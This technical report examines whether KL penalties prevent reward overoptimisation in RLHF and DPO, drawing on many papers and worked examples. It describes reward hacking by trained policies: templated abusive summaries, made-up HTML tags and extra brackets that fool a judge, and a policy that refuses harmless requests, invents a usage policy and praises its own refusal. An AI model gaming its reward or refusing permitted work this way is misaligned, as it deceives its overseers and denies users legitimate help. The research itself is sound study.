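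A separate reward model trains on the same pairs with the same kind of loss, so in principle its scores could also grow without limit. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its scores finite, and that DPO loses this protection. Finite scores make the KL penalty effective again. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. With scores between −4 and 4 and β at 0.1, the limit is 80 nats. This limit is loose, but DPO has none because nothing bounds its implicit reward.

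Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise, which is the log-odds of being preferred. Raising a response's chance of winning a comparison from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. Its loss for a pair is

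$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats, and IPO pushes any larger margin back down. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that the target is the same for every pair, whether the choice was obvious or nearly a tie. Lambert explains that another remedy, conservative DPO, assumes a certain share of the labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, the best margin at β = 0.1 is a finite 22 nats.

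IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but it does not prevent displacement. In the worked example, log-probabilities of −22 and −27 give a margin of exactly 5 nats and an IPO loss of zero, although both responses are less likely than they are under the reference.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

At the end of the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight decline late in one of their training runs was a form of overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question with many more runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

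For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as their KL divergence continued to grow. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The team fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier work had used for policies trained against a reward model:

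$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

With positive constants $a$ and $b$, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this curve, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. GPT-4's judgement is also a proxy. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless the prompt also asked which summary was more concise.

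The results for SLiC complicate the explanation based on unanimous preferences. SLiC's loss, $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$, stops favouring a larger margin once the margin reaches $1/\beta$. If unlimited growth of the margin were the main cause of overoptimisation, SLiC should have resisted it better than DPO, but the two performed similarly. IPO did resist it better, so penalising margins that exceed a target may help more than only removing the incentive to increase them.

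Length is an obvious possible cause, since policies trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. The team added a correction for length to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, and at small divergences the corrected model did worse than the standard one. The overoptimisation remained and may have got worse, so the policies were exploiting other features besides length.

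The team also measured how much length alone explained the variation in the implicit reward. Length explained more in smaller models, as expected, but also in policies held closer to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest features in the data. A stronger constraint can thus make a policy's changes smaller but also more dependent on simple features such as length.

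A developer would have trouble noticing this during training, because within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Choosing β or a stopping point therefore requires separately evaluating the policy's outputs, as it does when training against a reward model.

### Where the probability goes

The symptoms resemble those of PPO against a faulty reward model, but the cause may be different. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a dataset covers a minute fraction of possible responses, so many policies have equally low losses, including some that favour responses nobody has compared. To check that this wasn't peculiar to language models, they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

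But displacement isn't always harmful. In the summarisation runs, the preferred responses became less likely while the win rate was still rising. This happens partly because developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses first. If the reference imitates them well, the average log ratio of the preferred responses is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy moves away from the reference.

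Song and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation: the policy may be extrapolating to something better than either response. In a version of their example, a short, a medium and a long summary each have a reference probability of one third. People compare the short and medium summaries and prefer the medium one. If the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on the amount of detail, training shifts probability toward more detail in general. Once the medium summary's log-probability exceeds the short one's by 2 nats, the probabilities are 2% for the short summary, 12% for the medium and 87% for the long. If readers would like the long summary best, DPO has found the best answer without any data on it, but if that summary is mostly padding, the result is the same length hack that a flawed reward model can produce.

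Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified model that picks each word independently from the same distribution. Suppose it has four words, initially equally likely, and people prefer "good clear summary" to "bad clear summary". The words that the two responses share cancel in the gradient, so training only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". By the time the margin reaches 6 nats, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437, but the probability of the preferred response has also dropped, from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "good good good" has risen from 1.6% to 75%. Real language models take context into account, but the example shows why pairs of similar responses are risky. Most of what makes the preferred response good also appears in the rejected one, and the loss does not reinforce what they share.

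The same effect can weaken a model's refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model that at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training made the refusals less likely, and the model could end up complying. Removing pairs whose responses were too similar, as measured by the model's internal representations, worked better than adding a supervised loss. The September 2026 paper still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

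In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) connect displacement to the KL penalty itself. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Let $t$ be the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's. Each response then contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t \ln t$ to the KL divergence, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, where it is negative. Summed over all responses, these contributions are never negative. But if the penalty covers only the dataset, cutting those responses to about 37% of their reference probability lowers it, and moving the freed probability to other responses adds no penalty. At the optimum of this objective, a dataset response has at most that fraction of its reference probability whenever some response outside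 the dataset has a reward at least as high. DPO training need not end at this optimum, but the loss does not distinguish it from the intended one.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t \ln t$ with $(\ln t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This in effect gives each response its own β, which grows as the response becomes less likely. At a base β of 0.1, making the rejected response 20 times less likely while leaving the preferred one unchanged reduces the loss to 0.002. DPO would need a margin of 60 nats to reach the same loss. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. Lambert considers the choice among such methods far less important than the starting model and the data, so changing the loss may have limited benefits.

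### When DPO solves the same problem

The defence of DPO is that it has the same solution as reward-model training with a KL penalty. Azar and colleagues confirm this under two conditions. The preferences must follow the model behind the pairwise loss, in which finite scores determine the probability of each choice, and the loss must be averaged over the full distribution of pairs and judgements instead of a finite sample. With finite scores, the lower-scoring response always has some chance of being chosen, so the first condition rules out unanimous preferences.

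The comparisons must also link all the responses that matter, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, comparing A with C often enough would fix the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio, the ratio of A to B, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would leave exactly one policy.

For language models, no dataset comes close to this. Song and colleagues measure coverage by a constant $C$, the largest factor by which any policy could make a response more likely than the reference does. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference's own responses, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{234}$ possible responses of 50 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability below $10^{-234}$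 under the reference, so $C$ exceeds $10^{234}$ and the bound is too large to be useful. For training with a bounded reward model, the corresponding constant covers only policies within the KL limit of $2R/\beta$. It is never larger than $C$ and may be much smaller, but it can still be very large.

DPO can still work in practice because networks generalise from the responses they have seen. It depends almost entirely on this generalisation, which plays no part in the guarantee. The method is best justified when the reference itself generated the pairs, people judged many of them, and training stops while the policy still mostly produces similar responses. The film-review experiment in the 2023 paper came close to these conditions, since the reference generated the pairs and the classifier that measured success also labelled them.

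Song and colleagues also tested what happens when training includes the missing part of the penalty. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs, but also samples responses from the current policy and penalises their KL divergence from the reference. The samples need no labels. On Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Model size | Method | KL from the reference (nats) | Win rate |
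|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The DPO loss had left the larger model at least 1.3 nats per token from its reference. Penalising the policy's own samples reduced that distance and improved the summaries, although the win rates remained below those reported for PPO. This penalty requires the policy to generate text during training, which DPO had made unnecessary.

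## Does the penalty reduce reward hacking? The measurements

HyPO's results suggest that penalising a policy's own samples can improve the policy. But the case for a KL penalty could rest on either of two claims. One is that the true reward falls once a policy has moved far from its reference, so something has to limit the distance. The other is that training with a penalty gives a better policy than training without one and stopping before the true reward falls.

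The first claim can hold without the second. Suppose true reward depends only on a policy's distance from the reference, rising to a peak at 10 nats and then falling. A penalty then only determines where the run settles, and a developer could get an equally good policy by stopping an unpenalised run at 10 nats. The evidence is strong for the first claim but mixed for the second.

### Human judgements at high divergence

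Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against the same reward model, each with a different β, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The labelers liked summaries from lightly optimised policies better than those from before optimisation, but as optimisation increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

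One of the most heavily optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token if its summaries kept to the 48-token limit. Its outputs had converged on a template. The gymnastics summary quoted earlier came from this policy. Its summaries of posts about an idle colleague and about old scars have the same misspellings ("negatively effecting", "thoghtwise") and end in nearly the same abusive plea. The summaries still give the gist of each post, so the policy had learned to combine ordinary content with phrases that the reward model overrated.

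The reward model was trained on little text of this kind. By the team's count, only about 5% of the model's training comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. This fits premise 1, that a learned reward is accurate mainly near its training data.

The curve shows, with real human judgements, that a very weak penalty gives worse summaries than a moderate one, which supports the first claim. It isn't a test of the second, because every policy on it came from a penalised run and there was no unpenalised run stopped early for comparison.

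### A reward model in place of the labelers

In place of human labelers, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

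They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero on each. PPO had no reference penalty except in one set of runs.

Gao and colleagues caution that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may match the gold model in ways it would not match people.

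For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence follows from *n* alone. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference's probability on responses that score lower than a given one. That response wins if it is among the samples and the other $n-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, so best-of-*n* multiplies the response's reference probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. For a winner, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

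$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

provided that no two responses tie. For $n$ = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. For $n$ = 60,000, the largest value in the experiments, it is about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ also never exceeds $n$, which means that best-of-*n*, like a quantilizer, caps how much more likely any single response can become.

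### Two fitted laws

In both kinds of optimisation, the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The paper calls the two constants α and β, but its β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, so this report calls them $a$ and $b$. Their values differ between the curves and also depend on the proxy's size and training data. Researchers later fitted the second law to DPO.

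The square root makes sense because KL divergence is roughly quadratic in a small change to the policy's parameters, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the change. The expected reward also changes in proportion to a small change in the parameters, so it should at first be linear in $d$. According to Gao and colleagues, Bai and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that reward grew approximately linearly with the square root of KL when training a helpful and harmless assistant. The proxy rewards in the new experiments also grew approximately linearly in $d$ at larger divergences, but no simple formula predicted them well.

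The gold reward peaks where the derivative of the fitted law is zero. For best-of-*n* the derivative is $a - 2bd$, and for reinforcement learning it is $a - b \ln d - b$.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
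| KL at that distance, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* law using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the law still fitted. The law for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at $d$ = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting point.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak is higher and occurs at a greater distance. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The distance at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, so a modest fall in $b$ can increase it substantially. If $a/b$ rises from 3 to 4, that distance grows by a factor of 2.7 and the KL divergence by a factor of 7.4.

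More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

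The law also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose the team retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals, each time on outputs from the current policy, and each stage covers a distance $d/k$ with the same constants. Adding up the stages gives

$$R(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

The peak then moves to $k$ times the original distance and becomes $k$ times as high. This can't continue indefinitely, since the law fails at very short distances, and Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions behind it. But it illustrates a real remedy, one that would let the policy go further before its quality declined.

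### The penalty as early stopping

In the remaining set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalty strengths. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, as if someone had stopped the run early.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was always wider with the penalty than without it. The team therefore left it out of its other experiments.

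The formula for the optimal policy suggests why the penalised run gets more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. No policy at a given divergence has a higher expected proxy reward than the reweighted reference at that divergence. A penalised run that has settled there has had time to approach this optimum, while an unpenalised run moves past that divergence as training continues. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no increase in true reward, so a developer who saw only the proxy reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved the policy.

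Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also report that PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did. They can't explain this difference.

Other methods can change the relation between gold reward and KL, even if the penalty does not. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n*, both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike at the same proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found with human judges that, at a given proxy reward, PPO and best-of-*n* produced summaries of similar quality, but PPO's policy was further from the reference.

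The earlier example with three answers shows how much the method can matter. The reference gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% and a hack 0.1%. Best-of-10 sampling returns the good answer 64% of the time and the hack 1%, for an expected true reward of 0.59 at a divergence of 0.89 nats (less than the formula gives, because samples often tie). The optimal policy under a KL penalty, with β set to give the same divergence, returns the hack 15% of the time and has an expected true reward of −0.38. Best-of-*n* uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the hack's inflated score doesn't affect it, whereas the KL-penalised policy raises an answer's probability exponentially with its score.

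Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimisation across methods. They point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a reward model that outputs only a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the synthetic experiment with such judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used those models as judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

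The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how it compares with the others. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

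The team tested the penalty with the largest of these judges, which has 14 billion parameters, and a Llama policy with 8 billion. They tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty, and found similar reward hacking in every run. They note that this agrees with the result from 2022. The test used only one pairing of judge and policy, so it can't show that no penalty would ever help, but the weights cover a hundredfold range.

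The judge would have looked reliable beforehand because its agreement with the gold standard on held-out answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This is the weakness premise 1 describes, since those answers came from ordinary models, not from a policy trained to score well with the judge.

In the same study, policies trained with judges that did reason before scoring earned very high gold scores. The researchers read the outputs of one Llama policy and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. A gold standard that is itself a model can therefore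 miss hacking altogether, and an experiment that relies on one can wrongly find that a penalty has no benefit.

### Evidence that the penalty beats early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues got a different result. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using reward models trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences, and measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred a policy's answers to those in the dataset. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, so this experiment directly tests the second claim. In a second experiment, policies solved school maths problems, and a small language model that was given the correct answer scored their solutions from 1 to 5.

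| Task and policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Moving reference | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
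| Maths, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The instruction results are win rates, and the maths results are the share of problems solved. On instructions, the KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points at every size. If the penalty only affected where a run settled, the two methods should have done about equally well.

In the maths experiment, the larger policy trained without a penalty ended up far worse than before training. Unpenalised policies had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. This comparison is weaker evidence for the penalty, because accuracy without it peaked early, and stopping then would have avoided much of the loss. For the smaller policy, the difference between training with and without the penalty is within the variation between random seeds.

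The team also tuned the strength of each form of regularisation, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well. This may explain part of the advantage on instructions, though probably not 9 points.

A difference between the algorithms may explain why this study disagrees with the other two. Gao and colleagues used PPO, and Liu and colleagues used a version of GRPO with the same kind of clipping, which limits each update, so the policy was already being slowed down in both cases. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, and clipping never affects the first update on a batch. In their experiments, the KL penalty may have slowed the policy as clipping did in the others. This would fit the unexplained 2022 observation that PPO's limit on updates reduced overoptimisation, but nobody has tested the explanation by switching clipping on and off with everything else unchanged.

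### Seeking flat regions instead of nearby ones

The best results in the table come from a method that ignores distance from the reference. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the new term. The term penalises the policy for being anywhere that a small change in its parameters would change the proxy reward sharply.

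The reasoning is that true quality usually changes gradually. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing should get nearly the same reward, so if the proxy scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. For example, an invented HTML tag can turn a low score into a high one. A policy that depends on such a quirk sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy lose most of the gain, so a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to depend on one.

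The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer away from steep regions. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the more than seven seconds needed to generate the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a connection between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, but only for continuous actions and a smooth true reward, whereas text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong over a broad, flat region. The method would then offer no protection and might even move the policy into that region. A reward model that consistently gives longer answers higher scores might be an example.

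Still, their experiments show that a policy can avoid hacking without staying close to its reference. When they repeated the whole procedure with different reward models, gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage with the weakest reward model, where the penalty should be tightest according to the classic argument.

### Moving the reference

Moving the reference is even harder to reconcile with the classic argument. ProRL, a 2025 training method, periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, this was meant to stop the KL term from dominating the objective once the reward had stopped improving. They replaced the reference at fixed intervals and tested whether this also reduces reward hacking.

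If the argument is right, resetting the reference to the current policy should increase reward hacking. The reward model stays the same, its training data still lie near the original SFT model, and every reset lets the policy move further away. In the example with three answers, two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.5, which made the policy much worse than the original reference.

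In the experiments on Reddit summaries described earlier, three of the four models instead had win rates 8 to 16 points higher than with a fixed penalty. The gold reward model that judged them had also labelled the proxy's training data. The best policies were further from the SFT model than the argument implies they should be, so closeness to the SFT model can't have marked where the reward model was useful. No weaker fixed penalty did as well, so the path a policy takes during training must matter as well as its distance from the SFT model.

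Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. The gradient is briefly large after each reset and shrinks only after the reward has levelled off, so they recommend training well beyond that point before the next reset. In this account, the penalty helps by letting the policy settle several times during a run, and which model it settles near matters less.

The evidence for resets is uneven. On instruction-following, the moving reference did slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest model and worse for the other two. Resets also made little difference to DPO. The team suspects this is because DPO has no separate reward model with narrow peaks to exploit. A moving reference still has a KL penalty between resets, so these results are stronger evidence against a fixed reference than against penalising divergence.

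### A budget for when nobody can see the true reward

Defenders of the penalty can reply that early stopping only works if you know when to stop. Researchers can use the gold model to find the peak in the synthetic experiments, but nobody can see it in ordinary training. A penalty at least limits how far the policy may move from the reference.

This is a fair point, but a rule to stop at 10 nats also sets a budget, so the penalty's advantages over such a rule are more modest. With the penalty, training can continue within the budget, which helps if the policy still has something to learn there. The penalty also applies to each response, whereas a stopping rule based on average divergence may not trigger when the policy has changed drastically on only a few prompts. Neither method provides a way to choose the size of the budget, and if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even a small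 budget may not be safe.

In the 2022 results, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policy sizes. A team could therefore find the peak with a small policy and some human labels, then use that divergence as the budget for a larger policy trained against the same reward model. The team would have to measure the budget again for any new reward model or algorithm, because changing either one moves the peak.

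### Different penalties under one name

Another reply is that some experiments may have tested a weak version of the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the common forms. When PPO subtracts the log ratio from the reward, the force pushing an output's probability back down is proportional to $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GRPO usually puts a different estimate of the divergence directly into the loss, which makes the force proportional to $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$.

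The two nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference. If an output has become 10% more likely, the first is 0.095 and the second is 0.091. But if an output's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5, the first is 6.2 and the second is still below 1. GRPO's form can never exceed 1, so it is weakest against the outputs that the penalty is meant to suppress.

A short calculation shows what GRPO's form penalises instead. A constant push on every output averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so only the part with $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ has any effect on average:

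$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the direction that barely registered the garbled text in the earlier table of summaries.

GRPO also divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. As a policy learns to get nearly the maximum score every time, its scores bunch together, and this division magnifies the small differences that remain. The penalty isn't rescaled, so when the standard deviation is 0.05 points, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.005 would on the original scores. Both features may have contributed to the penalty's failure in the experiment with language-model judges, so that result is weaker evidence against PPO's form of the penalty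 than against GRPO's.

The same authors cite ProRL as evidence that the KL term still helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable. ProRL used a form of the term whose gradient matches PPO's, but it also changed its reference during training, so its success doesn't show that a fixed reference would have done as well.

### Limiting the damage without repairing the reward

Even a well-implemented penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that staying near a reference can suppress valuable improvements and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". They instead assume that the reward model is wrong by up to a certain amount and choose the policy with the least regret in the worst case, where regret is the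 gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the true rewards.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the total error in these scores could be as large as 1. Maximising the proxy would always give the first response. The method gives the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, because a difference of 0.2 is too small to rely on. If the proxy rewards were 3 and 1, the method would always give the first response, so it would not stop a hack that the reward model overrates by more than the assumed error.

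In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the policy reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The objective contains no KL penalty, but the method still uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. It assumes a larger error in the reward as that distance grows, on the grounds that reward models usually become less accurate as a policy drifts. Wang and colleagues thus keep the part of the classic argument that treats distance as a sign of unreliability, but they use distance to decide how far to trust the reward instead of penalizing the policy for moving.

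## What a small KL divergence does and does not guarantee

A KL budget makes sense only if a policy that stays within it can't go badly wrong. This is the second claim in premise 3, that KL divergence is the right way to measure how far a policy has moved from the outputs on which the reward is accurate. Experiments can test the claim only on the policies that training produces, whereas theory can cover every policy within the budget, including the worst one.

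### From a limit on KL to a limit on error

Let $g(x,y)$ be the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, measured as proxy minus true. If a policy's average proxy reward rises by 3 points and its average gap rises by 1, its average true reward rises by 2. A guarantee about the true reward therefore needs a limit on how much the average gap can grow.

The strongest assumption is that the gap between the learned and true rewards is small for every possible response. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for cases where no available reward function matches the true reward exactly, assuming that the best one is within a known distance ζ of it everywhere. But a reward model that accurate would be safe without a penalty, since maximising its score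 would give a true reward within 2ζ of the best possible. The paper's learner also receives a noisy measurement of the true reward after every response, whereas a policy trained against a frozen reward model never does.

KL divergence matters when the gap is small on typical reference outputs but may be large on rare ones. The relevant tool is the change-of-measure inequality, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states as a lemma. It also follows from the earlier formula for the penalised objective, with the gap in place of the reward. For any positive number $s$,

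$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \le s\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + s \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{g/s}\right]$$

The first term grows with the policy's distance from the reference. The second depends only on the reference's own outputs, but the exponential gives large gaps much more weight. With $s = 1$, an output with a gap of 30 counts about $10^{13}$ times as much as one with no gap. If the average of these exponentials is finite for some $s$, a limit on KL also limits the average gap. Otherwise, the inequality gives no limit.

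Which case applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution under the reference policy. A tail is light if the probability of a gap larger than $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, works out the bound for rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Applied to the gap, it becomes

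$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where σ measures the spread of the gap under the reference. With σ at 0.5, a policy 2 nats away can have an average gap at most 1 point larger than the reference's.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a version for gaps that always lie in an interval of width $M$, where the limit is $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of $M$. At 2 nats it equals $M$, which is no restriction, and Ziegler and colleagues aimed for well above that, at 6 to 10 nats. Reward models also have no natural $M$ because, as Mroueh points out, their last layer is usually linear, so nothing in the design limits their scores.

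The same inequality limits the proxy reward itself, whatever algorithm trains the policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimal policy's gain in proxy reward is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normally distributed rewards, this gain equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which offers a second explanation for the square-root growth of proxy reward in experiments.

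### One output in a trillion

Suppose the reference produces a certain worthless output with probability $10^{-12}$, and the reward model gives it a score of $10^6$. All other outputs score about zero. If training raises the probability of this output to $10^{-3}$, the expected proxy reward rises by $10^{-3} \times 10^{6} = 1{,}000$. The KL divergence is

$$10^{-3} \ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 = 0.0197$$

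The output has become a billion times more likely, but it still appears only one time in 1,000. Its contribution to the divergence is the logarithm of the increase, 20.7, multiplied by that frequency. The total is 0.02 nats, about the same as for PPO's first update on the hopping robot.

A KL budget of 10 nats would let the policy produce this output up to 39% of the time. With a fixed β of 0.1, the optimal policy would produce it almost every time. Limiting it to one in 1,000 outputs would require a β of about 48,000.

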